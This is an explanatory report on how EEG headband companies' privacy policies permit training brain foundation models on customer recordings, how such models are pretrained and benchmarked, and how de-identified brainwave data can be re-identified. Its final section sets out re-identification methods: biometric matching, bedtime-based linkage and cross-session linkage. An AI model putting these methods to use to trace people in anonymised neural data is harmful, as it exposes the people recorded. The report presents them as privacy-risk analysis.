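EMOTIV describes its model, Axon, on its website as a "universal EEG foundation model / Large Brain Model". "Large Brain Model" is easy to confuse with LaBraM, the academic model trained on about 2,500 hours of EEG and described in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*.

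EMOTIV had been working towards such a model for some time. Its researchers and a team at Monash University in Australia developed an earlier system that learns from unlabelled EEG and presented it at a 2024 conference. EMOTIV suggested in its announcement, *EEG2Rep*, that the result could lead to a foundation model.

In January 2025, EMOTIV's chief executive, Tan Le, told customers and partners that the company was building a foundation model. In the letter, *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, Le (2025) credited users with helping to create "the world's largest dataset of EEG data" and said the model drew on it. The letter doesn't give the dataset's size in hours, so readers can't compare it with the 16.7 million hours that Interaxon has advertised. Le also wrote that EMOTIV had given users "the opportunity to share their data", which is a generous description of the terms in the July 2025 policy.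 Under that policy, EMOTIV received the recordings of anyone who accepted the license and restricted the service for people who opted out.

EMOTIV's help page *How is my data stored and used?* came closer to telling customers about the AI training than its privacy policy did. The page explains that "anonymized" recordings in the company's cloud help EMOTIV develop new algorithms.

EMOTIV's policy depends on an unusual definition that separates personal information from "non-identifiable information such as EEG Data". EMOTIV states that EEG data on its own "does not and cannot identify you". This is a scientific claim as well as a legal definition, and EMOTIV gives no evidence for it in the policy.

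The definition is also broad enough to cover the scores and facial expressions that EMOTIV's software derives from the signal. A similar exclusion applies to demographic details, which include age, gender, country of birth, country of residence, handedness, education, musical ability and the number of languages a person speaks. None of these identifies anyone by itself, but the combination might. For example, there are probably few left-handed women of 47 who were born in Chile, live in Norway, speak four languages and play an instrument.

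EMOTIV has not consistently treated EEG data as non-personal. Elsewhere in the same policy, it says that it collects protected health information, which it defines as *individually identifiable* health information, when customers submit EEG data. EMOTIV's *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation*, a statement welcoming Colorado's law on neural data, called such data "highly personal and private". This doesn't strictly contradict the policy, because data can be private without identifying anyone, but a customer who read the statement would hardly expect EMOTIV to classify their brainwaves as non-personal. The July 2025 policy came almost two years after Chile's Supreme Court ruled against EMOTIV in a case about a customer's brain data.

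### One clause, step by step

The most important sentence in EMOTIV's 2025 policy is in a paragraph about data sharing. It allows the company to use customers' "non-identifiable EEG Data" to provide the service, to do research and "to improve the Services". Together with the definitions, it permits AI training as follows:

1. The customer accepts the license agreement, which they must do to use the product. EMOTIV treats this as agreement to the data use as well.
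2. The agreement covers "non-identifiable" EEG data. This sounds like a limited portion of the recordings, but under EMOTIV's definition it means all of them.
3. EMOTIV may use the data to improve its "Services", a term that includes its hardware, software, cloud storage and websites. A model that produces a better stress score is part of the software, so training the model improves the Services.
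4. The customer may ask EMOTIV to delete their personal information or stop using it for certain purposes. EEG data is not personal information under the policy, so these rights don't clearly reach it.
5. When the customer closes the account, EMOTIV may keep the recordings without the name, again to improve the Services.

If a customer withdraws consent and closes their account, EMOTIV promises to destroy the link between their name and the random number attached to their EEG recordings. The company can keep the recordings on its servers and could later use them to train a model without breaking its privacy policy, even if it had never told the customer about AI training.

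The same definition weakens the protection if somebody buys EMOTIV. A new owner may use "Personal Information" only as the policy allows, but that term doesn't cover EEG data.

The phrase "improve the Services" covers using customers' recordings to fix a faulty focus score, which few customers would object to. It also covers training a general-purpose model that the company could later adapt for uses the customer never imagined. There is a reasonable case for broad wording, since a company can't list every technique its engineers might try. But EMOTIV already had a general-purpose model in development when this policy took effect, so it could have named that use.

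None of this shows whether the clause is legally valid. A court can reject a company's definition of personal information, and customers may have rights that a policy can't remove.

### EMOTIV's reported change to opt-in

The *Science* investigation found that EMOTIV had trained its Large Brain Model on recordings from users of its high-end devices, according to 許. EMOTIV then changed its policy to allow model training on de-identified neural data only if the user explicitly opts in.

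If that description is accurate, EMOTIV has gone much further than Interaxon, whose reported change was to disclose the practice. The new rule would also cover de-identified recordings, which the 2025 policy left almost unprotected. Future training would no longer include data from users who do nothing.

However, 許 doesn't report whether the opt-in covers recordings that EMOTIV already held, or whether the company will retrain Axon without the recordings of people who decline. If the opt-in applies only to new recordings, EMOTIV could continue to train on everything it collected earlier.

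It is also unclear how much of the change resulted from the investigation. 許 attributes it to the resulting public pressure, but EMOTIV began reorganizing its policies before the article came out. EMOTIV's *Cookie Policy* (2026), in force since August 6, refers readers to a separate policy for consumer health data. Some American states require companies to have one, so new laws may have played a part. EMOTIV also promises in the cookie policy not to use EEG data for targeted advertising, which is useful but doesn't address AI training.

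By June 2026, EMOTIV's website advertised "explicit consent models." Under the 2025 policy, experiments required explicit consent, and other companies had to get it before receiving a user's EEG recordings, even from their own apps. EMOTIV, however, could use recordings from every app on its platform because the user had accepted a license.

The people wearing the headsets may not have accepted that license. EMOTIV sells research-grade systems to universities, and a laboratory can record many volunteers while logged in to one account. Under EMOTIV's 2025 policy, the account holder promises that anyone they record has given informed written consent to EMOTIV's use of their information. A volunteer would therefore depend on a researcher to explain the policy of a company they might never have heard of. It is unclear from the coverage whether such recordings went into Axon.

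### Neurable's new terms

Neurable's 2026 terms come closest to naming AI training. They allow the company to use de-identified recordings to improve its service, "including its models and features". The clause doesn't contain the words "AI" or "training", and "models" could mean several things to someone who doesn't work in technology. Neurable also warns in the terms that AI models may generate the app's reports, but this warning is about the product's output, not how the company uses users' data.

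The new terms also tighten the rules on sharing. Under the 2024 policy, Neurable could share de-identified data with third parties for its "lawful business purposes", which could include almost anything legal. The company now promises to get separate consent before disclosing de-identified recordings to anyone except its service providers. It also promises not to expand its use of neural data by changing the terms unless the user agrees separately.

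When a user deletes a recording, Neurable loses the right to use it under the user's name but can keep using the de-identified version. A user who wants to keep a recording out of Neurable's models therefore has to refuse before the company de-identifies it.

Neurable's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2024) makes the same distinction. It lists brainwaves among the data Neurable may de-identify, and it excludes de-identified data from its scope. Once Neurable removes the identifying details from a recording, the user's rights under the policy no longer apply to it.

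Neurable's new terms allow only the uses that its privacy policies and the user's consent permit, so the wording of the app's separate consent request could determine whether the company may train AI on a recording.

A user who thinks Neurable has broken its promises would have limited options. The terms require individual arbitration for most disputes and rule out class actions. They also cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is more. The app is currently free, so the cap would normally be $100. The cap doesn't apply where the law forbids such limits, and regulators can still act.

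Neurable revised the terms ten days before the first news reports of the *Science* investigation. It might have been responding to the reporters' questions, but it was also launching new headphones that month, and companies often update their terms for a new product.

### Neurosity's old policy

Neurosity's policy mentions machine learning once, as a way of producing results for the user, and does not mention AI training. Neurosity wrote the policy for an earlier device, the Notion, years before companies began to advertise brain foundation models, so the omission is weak evidence that the company wanted to hide something.

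Neurosity's policy may not describe what the company does. In the policy, Neurosity states that it records and stores sensor data, including brainwave patterns, and may use it for research and product enhancement, but on a help page it states that it doesn't store brainwaves. Most likely, the practice changed and the policy didn't, or the policy always allowed more than the company did. Neurosity also promises not to share "Meditation Data" with new studies if a user withdraws from the research program, but it never defines that term, and the policy describes an app for tracking emotions and practising imagined movements. Somebody probably adapted the text from a meditation company's policy.

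Of the three companies, Neurosity comes closest to promising not to sell data. It says it won't "disclose, trade, rent, sell, or otherwise share personal information" without consent, except where its policy allows it. One exception lets Neurosity transfer personal information "as an asset" in a merger or bankruptcy. The promise also doesn't cover de-identified recordings, which Neurosity may keep using after a user deletes their account. If a user abandons their account instead, Neurosity may keep their personal information for up to ten years.

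In a 2026 article on brain data privacy, Neurosity itself asks whether a company has truly deleted someone's data if a model has already learned from it. It also calls shared EEG a "time bomb" because future AI may extract information from a recording that nobody can extract today. Both concerns are good reasons for Neurosity to update its 2019 policy.

Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so works under medical rules, has a better-worded policy. It lists neural signals among the sensitive data that the company uses only as far as its services require, unless the person opts in. But its examples of necessary uses include "device development", and a company could argue that training a model is part of developing a device.

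### BrainCo's denial

BrainCo sells a headband called FocusCalm. In September 2025, Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo* alleged that the company had probably collected brain data from schoolchildren and elite athletes while receiving money from the Chinese state. A BrainCo spokesperson denied collecting customers' brain data and said the app deletes it after each use. The company also denied working with the Chinese military.

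The reporters had some evidence against the first denial. BrainCo's own privacy policy listed EEG among the personal data its devices collect, and a trainer who used the headbands with athletes said the data was saved in the cloud. Purging data "from the application" also would not delete any copy on a server. But a former BrainCo executive told the reporters the company wasn't collecting much data, and the founder's boasts about a "massive amount" of it may have been marketing.

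Hunterbrook Media has an affiliated investment fund, Hunterbrook Capital, which gives it an unusual business interest. It disclosed that the fund held no positions related to the article at publication, but that this could change. This interest doesn't make the reporting wrong, but it is relevant because BrainCo was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

A 2019 Chinese article based on an interview with BrainCo's founder stated that EEG data can't cross borders but that models trained on it can. That statement disappeared from the article after Hunterbrook Media sent BrainCo questions. If a privacy policy restricts only the transfer of recordings, a company could keep every recording in one country and still send a model trained on them abroad.

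### The 2024 review of 30 companies

The Neurorights Foundation, an American group that campaigns for legal protection of brain data, published an earlier survey of the industry in April 2024. Genser and colleagues read the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies whose products people could buy online. They compared the companies' practices with half a dozen international data protection standards.

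The review's best-known finding is that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, still cited the review two years later.

In the *Science* review, 51 of 57 companies, or 89%, did not explicitly promise not to sell brain data. This does not show a slight improvement from that 97%, because the 97% is about access and the 89% is about sale. The same company could do badly in one review and well in the other. To measure a trend, someone would have to ask the 2024 questions again about the same companies.

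The samples differ too. Genser and colleagues wrote that at least 30 products were on sale to the public, so their sample may have covered most of the market they could find. It is unclear how many of their 30 companies were also among the 57 that *Science* reviewed, and the increase from 30 to 57 does not measure the industry's growth.

The reviews may also have covered different documents. Genser and colleagues included user agreements, while the coverage of the *Science* investigation mentions only privacy policies. This could affect the results, because a reviewer who read only privacy policies could miss the document in which the user agreed. Neurable put its clause about improving "models" in its terms of service, and EMOTIV used a license agreement to obtain permission.

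Despite these differences, both reviews found that few companies firmly limit what they may do with brain data. The foundation's campaigning gives it a reason to emphasize bad news, though its ties to the industry could lead it to play bad news down. Le names the foundation among the organizations whose ethics work EMOTIV supported in the year before the January 2025 letter.

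## How is an AI model built from brainwave recordings?

Engineers hide parts of each recording and train a model to fill in the gaps. The hidden parts serve as the right answers, so nobody has to label the recordings, and a company can use every sleep or meditation session its customers have uploaded. Engineers then adapt the model to a particular job, such as sleep staging, with a much smaller set of recordings that experts have labelled. In published tests, the best of these models usually beat small models built for a single job, but the margin is often narrow, and on some sleep and seizure tests it disappears.

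### Turning a recording into puzzles

Older AI models for EEG learned only from recordings that experts had labelled, for example as "seizure" or "non-seizure". *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a neurologist may spend days reviewing recordings to extract a few seconds or minutes of relevant activity.

Pretraining does away with the labels. REVE, an open model from researchers in France and Canada, is a good example because its makers published their method. This is the recipe that El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025), in *REVE*, describe, with numbers for a headband that has four electrodes:

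1. Filter the signal to keep frequencies from 0.5 to 99.5 Hz, and convert it to 200 samples per second. Rescale each session so that strong and weak signals become comparable, and clip extreme values.
2. Cut the recording into ten-second windows. With four channels, each window holds 4 × 10 × 200 = 8,000 numbers.
3. Divide each channel into short patches and turn each patch into a token, the unit that the model works on. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. With one-second patches, the window becomes 40 tokens. (REVE's patches overlap slightly, which adds a few more.)
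4. Attach to each token its time and the position of its electrode on the head. One model can then learn from both a four-electrode headband and a 64-electrode research cap.
5. Hide 55% of the tokens, or 22 of the 40.
6. Pass the 18 visible tokens through a transformer called the encoder, which relates each token to all the others. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the hidden waveforms.
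7. Measure the error and adjust the model's parameters, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the error smaller. Repeat with the next windows.

The 55% comes from *EEGDash Corpus* (2026), which describes retraining REVE from scratch with its released code. The recipe hides tokens in blocks because signals are similar at neighbouring electrodes and at neighbouring moments. If it hid tokens at random, the model could often fill them in by copying an adjacent patch.

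Applied to 50,000 hours, roughly the amount Interaxon acknowledged using, the recipe gives:

50,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 180,000,000 seconds

180,000,000 seconds ÷ 10 = 18,000,000 training examples

REVE's training goes through the data 17 times and can hide different tokens each time, so 18 million windows could provide about 306 million training examples. Interaxon's training method may differ.

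### Scoring the predictions

The error in step 7 is the masked-reconstruction loss. In slightly simplified notation, REVE's version is:

L = (1 / |M|) × Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖₁, summed over every i in M

- L is the loss, the number that training reduces.
- M is the set of hidden patches, and |M| is how many there are (22 in the example).
- i stands for one hidden patch.
- xᵢ is the signal that the electrode really recorded in that patch, and x̂ᵢ is the model's prediction.
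- ‖ ‖₁ means: take the difference at each sample, ignore minus signs, and add up the results.
- Σ adds the errors of all the hidden patches, and dividing by |M| gives the average per patch.

Suppose a patch had only three samples, with real values of 0.5, 1.0 and −0.2, and the model predicted 0.3, 1.1 and −0.2. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the patch's error is 0.3. If the only other hidden patch had an error of 0.7, the loss would be 0.5.

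Some other models, such as the academic model CBraMod, square the differences (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026, *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*). Squaring makes an error of 10 count a hundred times as much as an error of 1, whereas REVE's formula makes it count ten times as much. El Ouahidi and colleagues chose REVE's formula because EEG is noisy. With squared errors, noise from a few clenched jaws could dominate the training.

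REVE also has a secondary task, in which the model compresses the whole ten-second window into a single embedding, a list of numbers, and reconstructs the hidden patches from that list alone. The total loss is the main loss plus λ times the secondary loss, where λ sets how much the secondary task counts. To do well on the secondary task, the model must put the window's most informative features into the embedding, which makes embeddings useful for other tasks.

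### Adapting the model to a job

A pretrained model can fill in missing brainwaves, but few customers want that. To make a model that identifies sleep stages, engineers discard the decoder, keep the encoder, and add a small classifier that turns the encoder's output into a sleep stage. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it on recordings that experts have labelled. El Ouahidi and colleagues first trained only the classifier, then both the classifier and the encoder.

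The labelled sets can be tiny. The one for mental stress had 1,707 five-second samples, or about 2.4 hours. A sleep-staging set called HMC was much larger, at 137,243 half-minute samples, or about 1,144 hours.

El Ouahidi and colleagues trained their network, REVE, with and without pretraining to identify which of four movements a person was imagining. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without pretraining, REVE scored 54.1%, below the 58.1% of EEGNet, a small network that learns only from the labelled set. With pretraining, REVE scored 64.8%. Its whole advantage over EEGNet on this task came from the unlabelled recordings, which helps explain why companies want so many of them. The effect varies between models, though, and CBraMod gained only about two points from its pretraining.

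### Why recordings from homes became valuable

Pretraining made unlabelled recordings useful, and few organizations have many of them. Language-model developers could collect text from billions of web pages, but Hanley and colleagues note that brain data has no equivalent of the open web.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *EEG-FM-Bench* that REVE already uses a large part of OpenNeuro, a major public archive, and that existing public recordings may not be enough for another tenfold increase in data. Ten times REVE's data would be about 614,000 hours. Interaxon advertises 16.7 million hours, about 27 times that amount.

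Home recordings also cover everyday activities and long periods that laboratory recordings lack. People wear headbands while they type, watch videos or talk. Some wear them for months, so a model can learn how one person's brain activity changes over time. Hanley and colleagues expect companies to sell or license such data and report that some providers already license neural data to other developers.

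But home recordings have serious gaps, starting with the small number of electrodes. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with reduced sets of electrodes. Models that accept any electrode layout generally did better than models that expect a fixed one. That's encouraging for headband makers, but the test kept the electrodes most relevant to each task. For imagined movement, these are over the top of the head, where a Muse headband has no electrodes.

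*ZUNA*, by Warner, Mago and colleagues, presents a model from the San Francisco company Zyphra that estimates what missing electrodes would have recorded. In Zyphra's tests, the model beat the standard method on every dataset when more than 75% of the channels were missing. Going from a Muse's four electrodes to a hospital's 19 would mean estimating 15, or 79%. But the estimates draw on patterns in other people's recordings, so the model can't recover unusual activity at the back of the head that leaves no trace at the forehead or ears.

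Movement noise may be less of a problem for pretraining than it appears. CBraMod's developers excluded signals above 100 microvolts, which left about 9,000 hours of recordings. El Ouahidi and colleagues kept such signals when training REVE, which scored higher than CBraMod on average. REVE also had far more data and a different design, so the comparison doesn't show that noise is harmless. Its developers suggest removing low-quality recordings in future.

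Missing diagnoses are the hardest gap to fill. A model can learn what sleep usually looks like from a million nights of recordings, but the recordings don't show which sleepers later developed dementia. To learn that, a company still needs patients and doctors, or at least customers willing to share their medical histories.

Muse promises that engineers can adapt its model "without costly new datasets", but findings by Chen and colleagues weaken that claim. They compared ten models with and without pretraining while varying the amount of labelled data. Pretraining added an average of 0.4 points with 2% of the labels and 8.2 points with all of them, so it helped least where labels were scarcest. On the other side, Hanley and colleagues cite a model called BrainWave that needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease. But that is one model on one task, and the result may depend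 heavily on the choice of examples.

### Whose recordings trained which model?

| Model | Source of recordings | Amount | People | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE-Base | 92 public or on-request datasets, mostly clinical | 61,415 hours | 24,274 | 69 million |
| ZUNA | Public datasets | About 2 million channel-hours | Unclear | 380 million |
| Piramidal's seizure model | Probably hospitals | Over 4 million hours | Unclear | Unclear |
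| Interaxon's Foundational Brain Model | Muse customers | About 50,000 hours, or far more | Unclear | Unclear |
| Synchron's Chiral (planned in 2025) | Patients with implants | 20 patient-years | Unclear | Unclear |

ZUNA's total looks far larger than REVE's because Zyphra counts each electrode separately. An hour of recording with 20 electrodes is 20 channel-hours, so ZUNA's two million channel-hours could be 100,000 hours with 20 electrodes or about 31,000 hours with 64. Interaxon's 50,000 hours from four electrodes come to 200,000 channel-hours, a tenth of ZUNA's total. A headband maker needs to record several times as many hours as a hospital to collect the same number of channel-hours.

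Piramidal, the startup that developed a seizure-detection system with the Cleveland Clinic, has about 65 times as many hours of EEG recordings as REVE. It appears to make software but no headband, so the recordings probably came from hospitals. An intensive care unit can record a patient's EEG around the clock, which would make such a total easier to reach.

Synchron makes an implant that reads brain signals from inside a blood vessel. According to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*, the company planned to train its AI model, Chiral, on 20 patient-years of data from its clinical research. Even if the implants had recorded continuously, that would be about 175,000 hours from very few people. The implant records from much closer to the brain than a headband does, but Synchron can't collect data from half a million customers.

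Some companies combine public recordings with their own. Hanley and colleagues report that EMOTIV trained a foundation model on its own data and a public collection of recordings from more than 14,000 patients at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia. It's unclear whether this model was Axon or a separate research model. They also report that Neurosity released an open model built with the Temple data and "likely" data from its own device. Using device data would be hard to reconcile with Neurosity's statement that it doesn't store brainwaves, unless the company recorded volunteers or staff for the purpose.

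REVE and ZUNA show that a company can build a brain foundation model without using its customers' recordings. Public data also raises questions about consent, because patients who had an EEG twenty years ago could not have foreseen this use. But a headband maker could now download REVE as a capable starting point and fine-tune it on volunteers' recordings.

### Does more data beat a small model?

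More training data improves a model when everything else stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained REVE's design six times, on amounts ranging from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings, then fine-tuned each version on the same tasks. Average scores rose by 6.7 points when the labelled examples included the people in the test, and by 4.2 points when the test used new people. That is a fairly small gain for 50 times as much data, about three-quarters of a point per doubling for new people if the gains were evenly spread. The experiment didn't measure whether an hour of headband recordings improves a model as much as an hour of hospital recordings.

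Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. *AdaBrain-Bench* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four pretrained models with four trained only on labelled data, using 13 datasets. In tests on new people, the two best pretrained models averaged 64.6 and 62.7, while the best model without pretraining averaged 58.1. The other two pretrained models scored 58.4 and 55.0, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee an advantage.

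The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. These are the best scores from each group in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over all categories so that a rare sleep stage counts as much as a common one:

| Task and dataset | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (EEGMAT) | 73.9% | 88.9% |
| Sleep staging (SHHS) | 68.7% | 73.5% |
| Sleep staging (Sleep-EDF) | 69.6% | 69.5% |
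| Sleep staging (HMC) | 73.8% | 71.9% |
| Seizure detection (Siena) | 72.9% | 71.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that pretraining adds little on clinical tasks because clinical datasets already contain many labelled recordings. If so, pretraining is least useful for some of the applications that companies mention most often, including sleep staging.

Later benchmarks seem to disagree. Chen and colleagues compared 30 pretrained models with 25 others and found that the pretrained models did best on most of 57 tasks. A few months earlier, Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) had found in *NeuralBench* that pretrained models "only marginally outperform" models built for one task. Lead author Hubert Banville, now at Meta, is not an opponent of the approach, since Interaxon promoted his work on unlabelled EEG in 2021.

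Both findings can be true. Chen and colleagues ranked the models, and a ranking doesn't show the size of a lead, so a model can lead on most tasks by only half a point. The tests also differed. Banville and colleagues fine-tuned nearly all the models in the same way, and leaving out techniques such as REVE's two-stage method may have limited some models' scores. They also included very hard tasks, such as working out which word a person is reading or hearing, where even the best models struggle.

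In *EEG-FM-Audit*, Wang, Yang and Coyle (2026) carefully tuned both kinds of model on four datasets and found that the smaller models sometimes matched or beat the pretrained ones. Some of the advantage reported in other studies may therefore come from comparing a carefully tuned new model with a carelessly tuned old one.

REVE's results need similar caution. It beat CBraMod, the previous leader, by an average of 2.5 points across nine datasets, but more than half of that lead came from one imagined-movement dataset, where REVE was 12.6 points ahead. On the other eight, its average lead was about 1.3 points. Xiong and colleagues independently tested seven pretrained EEG models and also ranked REVE first on average, but found much smaller models remained competitive.

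A larger model isn't reliably better either. El Ouahidi and colleagues reported that the large version of their model produced more useful embeddings than the base version. But Chen and colleagues found that the base version scored higher after full fine-tuning, and they saw no consistent benefit from size across the models they tested.

Xiong and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the modest gains. They compared the parameter changes that would make a model better at filling gaps with those that would make it better at classification. The two sets of changes had little in common and often conflicted. Much of an EEG trace is background activity and noise, and a model can become very good at reproducing it without learning to recognize a seizure.

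Overlap between training and test data can also inflate the scores. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) notes that pretraining data included two common test datasets, CHB-MIT and TUAB. Chen and colleagues excluded such cases from their rankings. Banville and colleagues kept and marked them because they saw no clear sign that the overlap raised scores.

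The other flaw, testing a model on the same people it was trained on, can be much more serious. In an earlier test of stress detection that did this, a pretrained model reached 90% accuracy. When Lin and colleagues repeated the task with new people in the test set, three pretrained models and five older ones scored between 43% and 50%, no better than chance. Of the 17 people in the dataset, 14 had the same stress label in all their recordings, so a model could succeed by recognizing the person. A company's claim that its headband detects stress with 90% accuracy could have the same flaw unless the model was tested on people whose recordings weren't used to train it.

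### Company claims and published tests

In June 2025, Muse announced sleep staging "on par with expert sleep scorers". The press release leaves out the accuracy figure, the number of sleepers and the names of the datasets. The claim is plausible, partly because two trained scorers typically agree on only about four out of five stretches of sleep. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best models scored between 78% and 87% on a measure that is closer to simple agreement because it gives common stages more weight.

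However, those models used recordings from sleep studies, not from a headband. The published scores also give little reason to credit the Foundational Brain Model, since pretraining clearly helped on only one of the three sleep datasets. A smaller model with good labels might have done as well.

Muse also described its system as "going beyond human capabilities". A comparison with experts' labels can't establish that, because it counts every disagreement with the experts as a mistake by the model. To show that a headband was better than the experts, Muse would need other evidence, such as more accurate predictions of who develops a sleep disorder.

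Piramidal's model reportedly found about 90% of seizures in early research, but the reported result does not include a false-alarm rate. A detector that caught 90% of seizures but also raised an alarm in 45% of normal stretches would have a balanced accuracy of 72.5%, about the same as the best model without pretraining in the table above. With over four million hours of data, Piramidal's system has a good chance of being far better than that. But a nurse in an intensive care unit would need to know the false-alarm rate before relying on it.

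Zyphra calls ZUNA "a significant milestone" towards turning thoughts into text without surgery. The results it presents are about repairing and estimating EEG signals, which is useful to researchers but far from reading a sentence from someone's brain activity. Banville and colleagues tested other pretrained models on decoding words and sentences from EEG and found these tasks highly challenging even for the best models.

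## Can a recording be traced to a person after the name is removed?

A nameless recording can sometimes be traced to a person, because brainwaves differ enough from person to person that software can match two recordings made months apart. Somebody with a named recording of a Muse user could therefore look for the same user in a nameless dataset. With a headband's few electrodes, a single comparison of short recordings makes far too many mistakes to pick a person out of a large customer base, but recordings from several nights and other stored details can narrow the search. Researchers have tested several ways to hide identity in EEG data, but none has yet hidden it from every attacker while keeping the data fully useful.

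### What an attacker needs

Security researchers use the word "attacker" for anyone who tries to make such a match, including a curious employee or a company that bought the data legally. Nakamura, Goverdovsky and Mandic (2017), in *In-ear EEG biometrics for feasible and readily collectable real-world person authentication*, a study of sensors in earplugs, describe two standard tasks:

- Verification asks "Is this person A?" The attacker compares the nameless recording with one from A. An insurer that suspected a recording came from a particular customer would need only one other recording of that customer.
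- Identification asks "Who is this person?" The attacker compares the nameless recording with a reference set, which holds recordings from many known people, and picks the closest. The right person has to be in the set.

An EEG recording doesn't contain a name, so it can't be traced to a stranger who isn't in a reference set. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026), an audit of brain foundation models, therefore measures identity matching only for people already in the reference set. Fingerprints have the same limit, since police can't name the owner of a print unless they have that person's prints on file.

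The company that made the headband usually has the best reference set, its customers' accounts. If it keeps the original recordings there and a de-identified copy in a training set, it could trace each copy to an account with an ordinary search for identical stretches of numbers, because no two nights of raw EEG are alike. It would hardly need to analyse the brainwaves. A hacker who stole both sets or a buyer who acquired them could do the same. Deleting names from the training set therefore protects customers mainly against people who have only that set.

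To trace a recording to a person, an outsider would need that person's recordings from another source, such as a sleep clinic, a university experiment or a second headset maker. Few people have EEG recordings in two places today, but that will change if EEG headphones become common.

Other details in the files, besides the brainwaves, can lead to a name. An account code identifies the user to anyone who has the table pairing codes with names, and a device number could lead to a warranty registration or an online order. Start times can also identify someone. Suppose an attacker knows to the minute when a person switched on a sleep headband, and that bedtimes fall anywhere within three hours. One night has 180 possible start times, and three nights have 180 × 180 × 180 = 5,832,000 combinations, more than ten times the number of members Interaxon claims. Real bedtimes cluster, so the attacker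 would need a few more nights, but a phone's health app may hold months of records.

A lasting code is risky even if nobody can look up the name behind it. Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, a study of hospital recordings, keep such codes out of the data they would release because a stable code can connect one dataset to another. Even without the code, an attacker can use brainwaves to work out that two separately released recordings came from one person, without knowing who it is. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) call this cross-session linkage in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*. If one of the recordings later turns up with a name, the attacker can put that name on both.

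### How well brainwaves tell people apart

The best evidence on matching over long periods comes from Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*. They wanted to know whether brainwaves could replace passwords. Their data came from memory experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, with 345 people and 6,007 sessions, or about 17 sessions each. The method works like this:

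1. Cut each recording into one-second samples. With 93 electrodes and 500 measurements per second, a sample holds 46,500 numbers.
2. Train a neural network on 230 of the people to turn each sample into an embedding. The training pulls embeddings from the same person together and pushes those from different people apart.
3. Take 100 people whom the network has never seen. Store each person's first session as the reference, and use samples from later sessions as probes.
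4. Measure the distance between a probe and a reference. If it is below a chosen threshold, count the pair as a match.

The other 15 people helped the researchers choose the settings.

A stricter threshold reduces false matches, in which the system takes a stranger for the right person, but increases false rejections, in which it misses the right person. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two errors are equally likely. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. A high EER is bad for a login system, but it means that recordings in a training set are harder to trace to the people they came from.

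With all 93 electrodes, the equal error rate (EER) was 10.28%. It rose with the time between the two recordings, from 6.7% after a day to 14.3% after a year. In the fourth and fifth years it reached 24.6% and 47.5%, though few sessions were that far apart. Recordings thus become harder to trace as they age, but after a year they are still far from safe.

Fallahi and colleagues also simulated consumer headsets by keeping only the electrodes at the same positions and training a new network for each layout. These are the EERs:

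| Layout | One-second probe, any later session | Four-second probe, any later session | Four-second probe, next session only | Same, with two reference sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 93 electrodes | 10.28% | 6.22% | 3.04% | 1.54% |
| EMOTIV Epoc X (14) | 13.37% | 8.68% | 4.85% | 3.02% |
| DSI-VR300 (7) | 16.61% | 11.55% | 7.11% | 5.35% |
| Muse 2 (4) | 18.18% | 13.07% | 9.10% | 6.39% |

Cutting the number of electrodes from 93 to four less than doubled the error for one-second probes, probably because neighbouring electrodes record much the same signal. But the simulation used medical-grade recordings of people concentrating on a list of words. A real headband picks up more noise, so its error rates would probably be higher.

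A headband maker could also do better than these researchers because it has far more people to train on. The EER fell by about the same amount each time the number of training subjects doubled. If that continued, training on between 2,000 and 16,000 people, depending on the headset, might bring the system close to industry standards for biometric logins. Interaxon claims far more members than that, and its researchers have already described a training method like the one in step 2, though there is no sign that they used it to identify anyone.

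Matching across different devices is harder. When the reference and the probe came from two similar headsets, the equal error rate (EER) was about 12.5%. For a less similar pair it was 39% to 44%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. The network had trained on 122 people who used the first pair in that order, but on fewer than ten who had used the second pair. An attacker who wanted to match Muse recordings to hospital EEGs would probably need training data from a good number of people recorded on both.

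An EEG recording needs something to be matched against before it can identify anyone, so EMOTIV is partly right that EEG data on its own "does not and cannot identify you." But "cannot" is much too strong. A simulation of EMOTIV's own 14-electrode layout had an equal error rate (the rate at which false matches and false rejections are equally common) below 5% with four seconds of data from the next session.

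### One recording against 100,000 users

An EER of 18.18% sounds fairly accurate, but it is hopeless for searching a large customer base. Suppose an attacker has one second of a Muse recording and a reference set that contains the right person and 100,000 other users:

100,000 × 0.1818 = 18,180 false matches

The attacker has a list of about 18,000 names, which includes the right person 81.82% of the time. A name picked at random from the list would be right about once in 22,000 tries, compared with once in 100,000 without the EEG.

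Few attackers would use only one second of a recording. A four-second probe reduces the false matches to about 13,000. With two reference sessions and a probe from the next session, the number falls to about 6,400, though part of that drop comes from the shorter gap between sessions.

A whole night's recording would help identify someone less than its length suggests. Fallahi and colleagues found that with all 93 electrodes, lengthening the probe from four seconds to 32 lowered the EER only from 6.22% to 4.59%. They didn't test longer probes with the Muse layout. Data from one session also share much the same state of mind and the same electrode placement, so a headband that sits slightly askew affects all eight hours.

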